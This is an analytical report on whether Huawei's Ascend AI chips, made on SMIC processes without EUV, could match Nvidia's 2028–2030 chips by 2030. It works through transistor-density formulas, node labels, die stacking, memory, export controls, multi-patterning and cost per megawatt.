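# Could Chinese AI chips match the US chips of 2028–2030 by 2030, per chip and per megawatt?

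## The forecast and what it would take to be true

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The US company Nvidia designs the leading ones. China's leading designer is Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics company whose AI chips are called Ascend and whose phone chips are called Kirin. On 25 May 2026 He Tingbo, who heads Huawei's semiconductor business, gave a keynote speech at an engineering symposium in Shanghai. Alongside the speech, Huawei published a target for its high-end chips to have a transistor density equivalent to that of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 (Huawei, 2026). Transistor density is the number of transistors, the tiny switches in a logic circuit, per square millimetre of chip. The "1.4 nm" is a node label, a commercial name for a manufacturing process that no longer measures any feature on the chip.

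The target drew attention because China is behind in chip manufacturing. The Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah reported that day that China's most advanced proven manufacturing is at around 7 nm, while the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC already works at 2 nm and plans to introduce a 1.4 nm process in 2028. Huawei plans to close the gap mainly by stacking transistors rather than shrinking them. Its method, LogicFolding, splits one logic circuit across two or more bonded layers of silicon, so that more transistors fit in the same area.

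The 2031 target covers only density. Huawei gave no figures with it for an AI chip's speed, power consumption or cost, and supplied no independent performance data. He Tingbo's prediction about performance was less specific. She told the symposium that Huawei's mobile and AI computing would be "competitive" in the coming ten years.

Press coverage went further. Evertiq's *Huawei says it can deliver 1.4-nm equivalent chips by 2031* (2026) changed equivalent density to equivalent "capabilities". Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) considered what would follow if Huawei could make 1.4 nm semiconductors in large quantities, which is different from matching their density. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei claims sanctions-busting breakthrough with 1.4nm-class chips by 2031* (2026) credited the new design with processors that rival foreign ones and concluded that China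 could "dramatically close the performance gap". In September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of China, "They are going to get there by 2030", but Business Today's *China could develop advanced chipmaking machines by 2030* makes clear that he was talking about chipmaking machines, not AI chips.

With a date and a benchmark added, statements like these become a forecast that Chinese AI chips will equal the US AI chips of 2028–2030 by about 2030. This is a much stronger forecast than Huawei's. It combines four claims: equal transistor density, equal performance per chip, equal computation per megawatt of power, and equal cost per megawatt of data centre. Any of these can be true while another is false. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend chips, is an example. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, judged it a direct competitor to Nvidia's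 72-chip GB200 rack and more advanced by some measures, but it delivered 2.6 times less computation per watt.

### Dies, packages, memory and number formats

Performance per chip here means performance per package. A package is the finished product, which may hold several dies (single pieces of silicon) and memory, mounted on an interposer, a base layer of silicon with dense copper wiring. People use "chip" for both dies and packages. Nvidia announced its Rubin rack as "NVL144", counting dies, and later renamed it "NVL72", counting packages.

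Besides using denser silicon, a designer can raise a package's performance by putting more silicon into it. A single logic die can measure at most about 850 mm². Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, joins two dies of nearly that size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each. Blackwell therefore has roughly twice as much logic silicon per package, and that difference would remain even if the two chips had equal density. Huawei probably chose small dies because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect and the manufacturing process Huawei depends on is less mature.

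A logic die also has to receive data as fast as it can use them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies beside the logic die, connected to it by thousands of short wires. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions that share the same logic die but can perform quite differently depending on the task, because their memory differs. The 950PR's memory moves 1.6 terabytes per second, probably because Huawei gave it a cheaper, slower type while HBM was scarce. The 950DT's moves 4 terabytes per second. The slower version suits the stage in which a model reads its prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data. Writing the answer benefits more from the faster memory, because the chip has to read the model's weights over and over.

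Most comparisons still use peak arithmetic speed, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). This figure depends on the precision, which is the number of bits used to represent each number. Common formats use 16 bits (BF16), 8 bits (FP8) or 4 bits (FP4). Using fewer bits allows more operations per second but makes each one less precise. Some makers also quote speeds that assume the chip can skip zeros; "dense" figures do not assume this.

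Comparing chips in different number formats can easily make them look equal when they aren't. On paper, the Ascend 950 reaches 2 petaFLOP/s (1 petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second) at FP4, and Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, reaches almost the same speed at FP8. At FP8, the Ascend's speed is half the H100's. Nvidia's more recent B300 reaches 13.5 petaFLOP/s at FP4, which is 6.75 times the Ascend's speed in that format.

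### Who makes the chips, and what China cannot buy

Huawei and Nvidia design their logic dies but rely on foundries, companies that make chips for other firms, to manufacture them. Nvidia uses TSMC, and Huawei uses SMIC, the largest foundry in China. The foundry runs the lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and its process determines how densely transistors can be packed in a single layer. Huawei therefore depends on SMIC to meet any density target it announces. Nvidia gets its memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, while Huawei increasingly gets its memory from the Chinese company CXMT. Other Chinese firms, such as Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, also design AI chips and compete with Huawei for the same domestic high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

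US-led export controls keep Huawei from most of Nvidia's suppliers. Washington put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2019, and later barred foreign foundries that use American equipment, including TSMC, from making advanced chips for the company (The Tech Portal, *Huawei reveals new chip design breakthrough to counter US sanctions*, 2026). Export restrictions also stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print finer patterns than the deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that SMIC uses. Controls on HBM followed in December 2024. All these controls were still in place as of September 2026. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of a longer Epoch AI study, describes the lithography controls as a current constraint on Huawei, and the full study says the same of HBM. Associated Press' *Huawei unveils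 new chip technologies* (2026) describes China as cut off from some of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines. Proposals to loosen the rules have included allowing sales of finished Nvidia chips, particularly the H200, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* opposes. Such sales would give Chinese companies more computing power but would not help SMIC make denser chips.

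The Ascend chips Huawei sold up to 2025 are a poor guide to what Chinese factories can do by themselves, because Huawei still had access to foreign parts despite the export controls. In 2024 it obtained about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through a shell company, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the memory controls took effect. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, they found TSMC logic and South Korean memory. Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026.

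### What "by 2030" means

The lag is the number of years from the first shipments of a US chip to the first shipments of a Chinese chip with the same specification. A Chinese chip first shipped in 2030 would have a lag of two years if it matched a US chip from 2028, and no lag if it matched one from 2030. The forecast covers both outcomes, although the second is much harder to achieve.

Somala and Bye put the present lag in chip performance at four years, because the Ascend 950 of 2026 has half the speed of the H100 of 2022. By the strict definition the lag is longer, because the Ascend still hasn't matched the H100's arithmetic speed. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, so the lag would again be about four years. If so, even the easier version of the forecast would require Huawei to halve its lag in the roughly two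 years between then and the end of 2030.

The performance gap between Chinese and US chips can widen even if the lag in years stays constant. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's on-paper advantage per chip will grow from roughly 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027, but still puts Huawei three to four years behind throughout. The ratio grows because Nvidia's chips improve quickly with each generation.

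Huawei's density target is for 2031, a year after the forecast's 2030 date. Epoch AI reports that the company's roadmap for its Kirin phone chips has density rising from 238 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026 to 292 million in 2030, then jumping to 400 million in 2031. Two-thirds of the five-year increase comes in the final year. The text of *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He Tingbo, 2026), the technical paper behind the speech, is less specific, projecting a rise "toward 400 MTr/mm² and beyond" between 2026 and 2035.

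LogicFolding would also reach AI chips late. According to the paper, the Ascend 990 will be the first Ascend chip to use it, "around 2030", and a revised version in July kept that date, as TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reported. A chip released near the end of 2030 would be used mostly in later years. Nvidia's Feynman generation should begin shipping in 2028, reportedly with its own stacked logic on a 1.6 nm-class process. TSMC's 1.4 nm process should reach production in 2028 according to press accounts of its plans, or by 2029 according to Epoch AI. If Huawei hits its target on time, it will match the density of a process that is by then two or three years old.

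### From density to cost

Huawei's density target would lead to parity only if the gain in density carried through to performance per chip, then to performance per megawatt, and then to cost. Huawei's density figure may not be comparable with the usual figure for a process, because Huawei divides the transistors in all the stacked layers by the area of one layer, while the usual figure describes a single layer.

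Chips with equal transistor density would perform equally only if their packages also held similar amounts of logic silicon, got similar arithmetic throughput from each transistor and had memory fast enough to supply the data. Differences in these other factors could also favour China. Huawei plans large performance gains for its next two Ascend generations from bigger packages and circuits designed for low-precision arithmetic, with little contribution from density.

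SMIC's transistors remain in the 5–7 nm class when stacked, and Epoch AI expects a stacked chip to be less power-efficient than a single-layer 1.4 nm chip, even at the same density. He Tingbo writes in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026) that Huawei's principle is a law about time and "not an energy law". By her measurements, the AI block of the folded Kirin chip can either do its predecessor's work on a third of the power or run 141% faster and give off more heat per square millimetre than its predecessor. For a data centre, the relevant quantity is computation per megawatt, the FLOP/s that the equipment delivers for each megawatt supplied to it, which neither density nor the speed of one chip determines.

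The claim about cost per megawatt is the easiest of the four to misread. Capital cost per megawatt is the price of building and equipping a data centre divided by its power capacity for computing, in megawatts. The buyer wants computation, and the cost of a unit of computation is the capital cost per megawatt divided by the computation per megawatt. A data centre with a low capital cost per megawatt can therefore still be an expensive source of computation if it does little computation per megawatt. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this; an exaFLOP/s is 1,000 petaFLOP/s.

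| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost per megawatt | $40 million | $30 million |
| Computation per megawatt | 10 exaFLOP/s | 5 exaFLOP/s |
| Capital cost per exaFLOP/s | $4 million | $6 million |
| Power needed for 100 exaFLOP/s | 10 MW | 20 MW |
| Capital cost of 100 exaFLOP/s | $400 million | $600 million |

System B is 25% cheaper per megawatt but 50% more expensive per unit of computation. Its price would have to fall to $20 million per megawatt for the two systems to have the same capital cost per unit of computation, and it would still use twice as much electricity for the same work. Prices of individual chips already follow a similar pattern. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

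## What node labels such as 1.4 nm say about density

Until the 1990s, the name of a manufacturing process gave the approximate length of a transistor's gate, the electrode that switches it on and off, and half the spacing of the closest wires. Chipmakers aimed to double density with each generation. That meant halving the area of each transistor by shrinking its sides to about 0.7 times their former length, so each name was about 0.7 times the one before. Chipmakers later fitted in more transistors without shrinking every feature, by methods such as changing the transistor's shape or rearranging the circuits, but they continued the sequence of names with 14, 10, 7, 5 and now 2, 1.4 and 1 nm.

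The dimensions that determine density in a 1.4 nm process are far larger than 1.4 nm. Imec, a Belgian research centre that develops chip technology with the large manufacturers, expects gates 45 nm apart and rows of circuits 115 nm tall, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10nm silicon won't arrive until 2039* gives another imec dimension as 23 nm in "3 nm" silicon and 21 nm in the 1.4 nm class. PC Gamer calls it the distance between gates, but it is probably the spacing of the narrowest wires, because it is only about half of imec's gate spacing.

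TSMC promises "more than 20%" higher logic density from its 1.4 nm process than from its 2 nm process. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, put the ratio at 1.23 in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*. Imec's dimensions for the two classes give almost the same ratio, 1.22. If the labels were lengths, the density would double, since (2 / 1.4)² is about 2.

Below 2 nm, manufacturers name their processes in ångströms, which are tenths of a nanometre, so 1.4 nm is 14 ångströms. TSMC calls its process A14 and Intel calls its own 14A, while Huawei's target is a density equivalent to "14 Å (1.4 nm) processes". Writing "1.4A" is a mistake, because it would literally mean 0.14 nm, which is less than the distance between neighbouring atoms in a silicon crystal. TSMC's A14 process is unrelated to Apple's A14, a phone chip from 2020.

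Labels from different companies aren't directly comparable either. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density Impacted by BSPDN* (2025) relays figures of 184 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²) for Intel's 18A and 236 for TSMC's N2, even though 18A has the smaller label (1.8 nm against 2 nm). "Equivalent to 1.4 nm" therefore has no exact meaning unless whoever uses it specifies which company's 1.4 nm process they mean and how they count transistors.

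### Two ways to count

Designers build logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that sit in rows of equal height. Gates cross each row at regular intervals. The gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next, and the cell height is the height of the row. Gate pitch times cell height is the area of a rectangle that fits two transistors, one of each type that logic circuits need, sharing a gate.

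The usual measure of density is the Bohr formula, named after the Intel engineer Mark Bohr. It uses two common cells. One is a NAND gate, a simple logic circuit with four transistors, and the other is a scan flip-flop, a larger circuit that stores one bit:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in NAND gate / its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in flip-flop / its area)

In her paper on Huawei's method, He Tingbo uses a simpler formula:

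density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

He Tingbo's formula is based on two working transistors per rectangle, but real cells need gaps to isolate them from their neighbours. In a modern process, a NAND gate's four transistors need two gate positions, but the gap makes the cell three gate pitches wide, so it averages 1.33 transistors per rectangle. A flip-flop loses proportionally less space to gaps and averages about 1.7. The Bohr formula weights the two cells at 0.6 and 0.4, which gives about 1.48. A participant in a forum thread opened by Nenni, *2nm Leaked Logic Density Comparison from X (Rapidus TSMC, Intel Samsung)*, uses the same number to estimate density, dividing 1.48 by the gate pitch times the cell height. For the same silicon, the Bohr formula therefore gives a density about 26% lower than He Tingbo's.

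The difference shows up in N+3, the most advanced process that SMIC has in mass production. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis of the Kirin 9030 Pro, a Huawei phone chip made with N+3. Electron microscope images of the chip's cross-sections showed a gate pitch of 57 nm, and a cell height of 228 nm in all three types of processor core. The rectangle's area is therefore 12,996 nm², and dividing 2 by that area gives 154 MTr/mm², almost exactly the 155 that Huawei states for its chips before stacking. Ahmad and Wagner get 113.4 MTr/mm² with the Bohr formula.

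Huawei's 155 is thus consistent with an outside measurement, but it isn't directly comparable with the densities that analysts usually quote for TSMC and Intel, because Huawei uses a different formula. In Caixin's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026), Wu Zihao of Ronghe Semiconductor Consulting calculated that this formula gives a density 35.7% higher than the standard one. The teardown figures give the same difference (2 / 12,996 nm² is 153.9 MTr/mm², which is 35.7% more than 113.4 MTr/mm²).

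By the Bohr formula, N+3 is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, which Ahmad and Wagner measured at 107.7 MTr/mm² in a cheap MediaTek phone chip. TechInsights, a second teardown firm, found in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) that N+3 is "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. That fits the forum's figure of 138 MTr/mm² for TSMC's N5.

### From a formula to a real chip

A finished chip is less dense overall than either formula suggests. He Tingbo gives the area utilisation of Huawei's Kirin design as 68%, meaning that cells fill about two-thirds of the available area. Designers need the rest for things like wiring. At 68%, Huawei's 155 becomes about 105 MTr/mm², and its figure for the stacked Kirin of 2026 falls from 238 to about 162. Both figures are still based on two transistors in every rectangle. At the same utilisation, the Bohr figure of 113 for N+3 logic would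 fall to about 77 MTr/mm².

Caches raise a chip's average transistor density because memory cells pack transistors more tightly than logic does. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+3's densest memory cell fits six transistors into 0.026 µm², equivalent to 231 MTr/mm². A typical phone chip is 60% logic, 30% memory and 10% analogue and input/output circuits, according to a TSMC engineer cited in SemiAnalysis' *Apple's A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²*.

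A wrong density figure for TSMC's N5 process also survived the release of the first chip made with it, Apple's A14. Analysts had assumed that N5 reached more than 171 MTr/mm², but the A14 had 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 mm², or 134 MTr/mm². SemiAnalysis put this at 78% of the theoretical density and attributed the gap to memory cells, which had shrunk less than logic. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* later concluded that the assumed density was far too high. The forum's figure of 138 MTr/mm², calculated from the process's dimensions, supports that conclusion, since it is only 3% above the A14's density.

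A process can also have several densities, because foundries offer different sets of cells. Taller cells with more material in each transistor switch faster but take up more room. The forum's figures for TSMC's N3 family run from 124 to 215 MTr/mm². Kurnal (2025), in *MediaTek Dimensity 9500*, found that this phone chip uses the densest N3 cells for only part of its area, and a less dense set for its processor, graphics and AI cores. Ahmad and Wagner found only one set of cells in the Kirin 9030. Comparisons of N+3 with TSMC's headline densities therefore compare the density Huawei used with the highest density available to TSMC's customers, which can exaggerate the gap between actual chips.

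### Why wire spacing is a poor guide

Ranking two processes by one dimension alone can even reverse their order. The metal pitch, which is the distance from one wire to the next, is 32.5 nm in N+3's lowest wiring layer. It is 36 nm in Panther Lake, a processor Intel makes with its 18A process. SMIC's wires are about 10% closer together, although SMIC has to print them with repeated DUV steps. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* used this difference to claim that the Kirin chip has 10% higher transistor density than Panther Lake.

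N+3 is 38% less dense than Intel's 18A with its densest cells. The spacing of the wires inside a cell is only one of the things that determine the cell's size. 18A has a gate pitch of 50 nm and a cell height of 160 nm, which multiply to an area of 8,000 nm². The corresponding area for N+3 is 62% larger, partly because Intel supplies power from the back of the chip. N+3 cells have wide power lines along their top and bottom edges, in the same layer as the signal wires. Intel can use the whole front for signals, so it doesn't need to pack the wires as tightly.

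18A also allows a tighter wire pitch, 32 nm, than Intel used in Panther Lake. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the looser spacing to the chip's heavy use of the faster, taller cells. Those cells reach about 164 MTr/mm² by the forum's figures, so N+3 would still be 31% less dense. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* called the comparison with 18A "not exactly justified".

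### Counting the layers of a stack

Everything so far concerns planar density, the density of a single layer. Huawei's figures from 2026 onwards are footprint densities, which count every layer in the stack. Stacking two identical layers doubles the footprint density without making either layer denser, and it uses twice as much silicon.

The first chip to which Huawei applied this count went on sale in September as the Kirin 9050 Pro. According to TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026), Huawei gives its density as 238 MTr/mm², up 54% from 155 and well short of double. A teardown by the video channel Geekerwan, which Bùi describes in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, suggests some reasons. The upper die appears to use N+3 but the lower one the older N+2, and the vertical connections take up about 8% of the lower die's usable area.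 N+2 has a gate pitch of about 63 nm and a cell height of 252 nm, which gives 126 MTr/mm² on He Tingbo's formula. The two layers together would have 280, or about 270 after subtracting the area lost to the connections. He Tingbo writes that Huawei folded only selected parts of the design, which may account for some of the remaining difference.

*Первый чип Huawei с технологией LogicFolding* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, gives a conflicting figure of 28% for the density gain, citing the news site Huawei Central. That would put the chip at only about 198 MTr/mm² if the starting point were also 155. The article doesn't explain the discrepancy, and neither figure is an independent measurement.

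Applying the footprint count to US chips raises their densities too. Ahmad and Wagner applied it to AMD's MI450X, an AI chip that stacks a die made with TSMC's N2 process on top of one made with N3P. They got 460.2 MTr/mm² in 2026, which is the sum of the two processes' Bohr densities, about 236 and 224. On the same basis, they put Huawei's 2031 target at 295 MTr/mm².

The 460 is a theoretical maximum and a poor guide to how much arithmetic the chip can do. In AMD's earlier MI350X, the lower dies hold cache, input/output circuits and the on-chip network, while the upper dies do the computing, so AMD doesn't split individual circuits across dies as Huawei does. But a footprint density of 295 is still not evidence of catching up with a US process, because the MI450X, a stack of TSMC dies, has a much higher one five years earlier.

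### Huawei's targets on the usual scale

Huawei's roadmap has 292 MTr/mm² in 2030 and 400 in 2031, both on He Tingbo's formula. Because N+3 scores 113 on the Bohr formula and 155 on hers, multiplying by 113/155 converts her figures to the usual scale:

2030: 292 × 113/155 ≈ 213

2031: 400 × 113/155 ≈ 292

The number 292 appears twice by coincidence. It is Huawei's own figure for 2030 and the converted figure for 2031.

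For TSMC's current processes, Epoch AI puts the density of N3P, which Nvidia's Rubin uses, at roughly 224 MTr/mm², and TrendForce puts N2 at 236. No one can measure a finished A14 chip yet, so its density has to be estimated. Raising N2's figure by the 20–23% that TSMC promises gives 283–290, and applying the Bohr formula to imec's dimensions for the 1.4 nm class gives 285.

| Process or chip | Layers counted | Bohr formula (MTr/mm²) | He Tingbo's formula (MTr/mm²) | Where the figure comes from |
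|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3 | 1 | 113 | 154–155 | Teardown; Huawei |
| Intel 18A, densest cells | 1 | 184 | 250 | Press report, converted |
| TSMC N3P | 1 | 224 | 304 | Epoch AI, converted |
| TSMC N2 | 1 | 236 | 320 | Press report, converted |
| TSMC A14 | 1 | 283–290 | 384–394 | Estimate from TSMC's and imec's plans |
| Huawei Kirin 2026 | 2 | 174–175 | 238 | Huawei, converted |
| AMD MI450X | 2 | 460 | 624 | Calculation by Ahmad and Wagner, converted |
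| Huawei 2030 | Not stated | 213–215 | 292 | Huawei roadmap, converted |
| Huawei 2031 | Not stated | 292–295 | 400 | Huawei roadmap, converted |

Huawei's 2031 target is about equal to the estimated density of A14 on either formula, so the choice of formula doesn't undermine the claim of 1.4 nm equivalence. But mixing the two scales gives misleading comparisons. Setting Huawei's unconverted 400 beside a Bohr figure of 290 for A14 would suggest that Huawei will be 38% ahead. Similarly, Huawei's unconverted 292 for 2030 seems to match A14, but on the same scale it is slightly below N3P.

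The equivalence depends on counting the transistors in all stacked layers per unit of footprint. If Huawei reached 292 MTr/mm² on the Bohr formula with two layers, each layer would average 146, about half the density of A14. With three layers, the average would be 97, less than N+3 has now.

The conversion assumes a constant ratio between the two formulas. That ratio would change if SMIC changed the gaps between cells or its flip-flop layout, because those affect the Bohr formula but not He Tingbo's. For example, an older process that left two gate pitches between cells instead of one would have a lower Bohr density for the same gate pitch and cell height. Ahmad and Wagner's figures of 215 for 2030 and 295 for 2031 are within about 1% of the converted ones. They differ because the measured dimensions give 154, while Huawei states 155. The agreement confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test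 the assumption, because Ahmad and Wagner's figures also fit a constant ratio.

Other published densities are on yet another scale. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* reports TechInsights estimates of 313 MTr/mm² for N2 and 238 for 18A. Both are about 30% above the Bohr figures. Such estimates depend strongly on the assumed mix of cells, according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*. Comparing Huawei's converted 292 with TechInsights' 313 would wrongly suggest that Huawei's 2031 chips will be less dense than N2.

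### What density leaves out

Density doesn't determine how fast transistors switch or how much energy they use. TSMC expects A14 to run up to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or to use up to 30% less power at the same speed, as well as being denser. It claims a 4.2-fold gain in energy efficiency from N7 to A14 (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14*). Stacked 7 nm-class layers wouldn't get these improvements, although their shorter wires would save some energy. He Tingbo reports a 41% gain in power efficiency for the main processor cores of the first folded Kirin.

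The Kirin 9030 shows that a chip's efficiency can lag far behind its density. Its fastest core draws 4.5 W, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 W. A core that Apple introduced in 2020 is also 57% faster than the Huawei core at similar power. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the chip's weakness partly to Huawei's core designs, so the manufacturing process can't explain the whole gap.

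SMIC is closer to TSMC in on-chip memory, or SRAM, than in logic, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. Intel's 18A has a memory cell of 0.021 µm², about the same as TSMC's N3E and the older N5, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A*. TSMC's densest logic, by contrast, went from 138 MTr/mm² in N5 to about 215 in N3E. The estimated memory cell of SMIC's N+3, at 0.026 µm², is only 24% larger than N3E's, while N3E's densest logic is 90% denser than N+3's. SMIC's disadvantage in logic density therefore matters less when cache takes up more of a chip's area. TSMC has since made some progress with memory, and reports about 38 megabits per square millimetre for N2, compared with 31.8 for 18A.

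Density is also unrelated to yield, the share of manufactured dies that work. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*, TSMC's yield on a 256-megabit A14 test memory rose from just over 80% in April 2026 to nearly 90% about three months later, with no change in the process's planned density. Yield matters more for a stack because a fault in any layer can ruin the whole chip. If 90% of the dies in each layer worked and the manufacturer couldn't test them before bonding, only 81% of two-layer stacks and 73% of three-layer stacks would work, even if bonding never failed. He Tingbo said the first folded Kirin's yield was slightly better than its predecessor's, according to Caixin, but that comparison doesn't show what share of the chips work.

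## Making denser chips in China without EUV machines

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer of the chip, onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. Chemicals wash away part of the resist, and an etching step copies the remaining pattern into the material below. The closest spacing of lines that one exposure can print depends on the light and the lens:

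smallest pitch = 2 × k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process and can't go below 0.25. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, compared with 13.5 nm for EUV. They keep water between the lens and the wafer (immersion), which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. The formula then gives a limit of about 71 nm, and factories manage about 80 nm in practice. The closest wires in SMIC's N+3 process are 32.5 nm apart, far too close for a single DUV exposure.

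### Double and quadruple patterning

The simplest way to fit in twice as many lines is to split them between two masks. The factory prints and etches every other line, then prints and etches the rest in the gaps. Any misalignment between the two exposures makes the spacing between lines uneven.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids this problem by printing the lines only once:

1. The factory prints temporary lines, called mandrels, 80 nm apart.
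2. It coats them with a thin film, which covers their tops and sides and the gaps between them.
3. It etches straight down until the film remains only on the sides of the mandrels, as thin walls called spacers.
4. It removes the mandrels. Each one leaves two spacers behind, so the spacers are 40 nm apart.
5. It etches the pattern of the spacers into the layer below.

In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the factory repeats steps 2 to 4 with the spacers as the new mandrels, which gives lines 20 nm apart.

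The thickness of the film now determines where the lines go, so small errors in thickness or in the width of the mandrels still make the gaps uneven, and a second round adds its own errors. Spacers also produce only parallel lines, so the factory needs more masks to cut the lines into a circuit and to place the vertical connections between layers. It has to align each mask with the lines. All the extra steps take up machine time and can introduce defects. In *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, Lapedus quotes Sam Wang, a consultant, who expects lower yields and longer production times.

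The Kirin 9030 Pro shows signs of both methods. Ahmad and Wagner inferred quadruple patterning for its lowest wires, whose widths alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm. They inferred it too for the fins, the upright strips of silicon that form the transistors, which are about 32 nm apart, a quarter of the 128 nm between mandrels. The next two wiring layers have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, which double patterning can still produce. TSMC's N6 process doesn't need quadruple patterning for any of its wires. In the Kirin, the trenches that hold the lowest wires are noticeably narrower at the bottom than those in the layers above. SMIC probably intended some of this narrowing, because it helps copper fill the trench, but Ahmad and Wagner attribute its extent to the tight spacing.

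The line spacing DUV can achieve would allow much denser chips. Quadruple patterning can print lines about 20 nm apart, and the closest wires in a 1.4 nm-class process will probably be about 21 nm apart. In principle, DUV could therefore print the lines for a single layer with 300 MTr/mm² on the Bohr formula. With cells laid out as in N+3, that density would require a gate pitch times cell height of about 4,900 nm², compared with 12,996 nm² now. Ahmad and Wagner consider a gate pitch of 48 nm the practical limit even with EUV. At that pitch, the cells could be only about 102 nm tall, less than half their present height.

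Cutting and connecting such closely spaced lines would be much harder than printing them. Spacers can't multiply cuts and vertical connections as they do lines, so the factory would have to spread them over more masks. The allowable alignment error would also shrink with the spacing, because a smaller error could cut the wrong line. So although DUV optics would allow a density of 300, a foundry would still be far from having a process it could sell.

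### SMIC's path from N+2 to N+5

SMIC first used N+2 in a Huawei phone chip in late 2023, and N+3 followed in late 2025. Teardowns by two firms confirm the use of N+3. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, a report for the firm's subscribers, has since reconstructed the process layer by layer, including the full set of masks.

Between the two processes, SMIC reduced both the gate pitch and the cell height by 9.5%, which fits about 22% more transistors in the same area. It also used several methods that save space without finer printing. Each transistor has only two fins, which makes it weaker but allows a shorter cell. The contact to the gate sits above the working part of the transistor instead of beside it. TSMC's N6 uses EUV but doesn't place the contact this way, which helps explain why N+3 is slightly denser.

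Ahmad and Wagner projected the dimensions of N+4 and N+5 from the changes SMIC could still make, and they call both processes theoretical.

| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Closest wires (nm) | Density, Bohr formula (MTr/mm²) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 | 63 | 252 | 40 | About 93 | Calculated from its dimensions, assuming the same cell layouts as N+3 |
| N+3 | 57 | 228 | 32.5 | 113 | Teardown |
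| N+4 | 54 | 198 | Not stated | 138 | Projection |
| N+5 | 53 | 170 | About 34 | 164 | Projection |

For N+4, SMIC would probably start by running four wires instead of five between the power lines of each cell, which would make the cell shorter. It would also have to put the two types of transistor closer together. Intel has already made chips with the projected gate pitch, about 54 nm, without EUV. But the pitch of the third wiring layer would have to shrink from 40 nm to about 35 nm, which is too fine for double patterning. The second layer might need quadruple patterning as well. Ahmad and Wagner find each change plausible but expect the combination to be harder and take longer than the step from N+2 to N+3.

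For N+5, SMIC would move the power supply to the back of the wafer, as Intel does in 18A, and would also move some of the transistor contacts there. The cells could then be shorter even with the wires on the front slightly further apart. SMIC would have to thin the wafer until it could reach the transistors from behind, and align the back with the front. The projected density is about that of the faster, less dense cells in 18A, but Ahmad and Wagner expect it to cost much more to achieve.

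Epoch AI also expects N+4 to be about 20% denser than N+3, at 137 MTr/mm². That is so close to Ahmad and Wagner's 137.8 that it may come from the same estimate, so the agreement isn't strong evidence. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's first AI chip made on N+4 will probably be the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, and expects SMIC to reach N+5 within about five years. If each process took two years, as N+3 did, N+4 would arrive in late 2027 and N+5 in late 2029. If each took three, N+5 would arrive in late 2031, too late for a chip sold in 2030.

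All of these processes need DUV machines, most of which still come from abroad. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs* put the domestic share of China's lithography equipment below 5% in May 2026. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) note in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that China could still buy an older ASML model, the NXT:1980. They consider it good enough for 7 nm-class logic, and probably for denser chips if SMIC can accept slow production and low yields.

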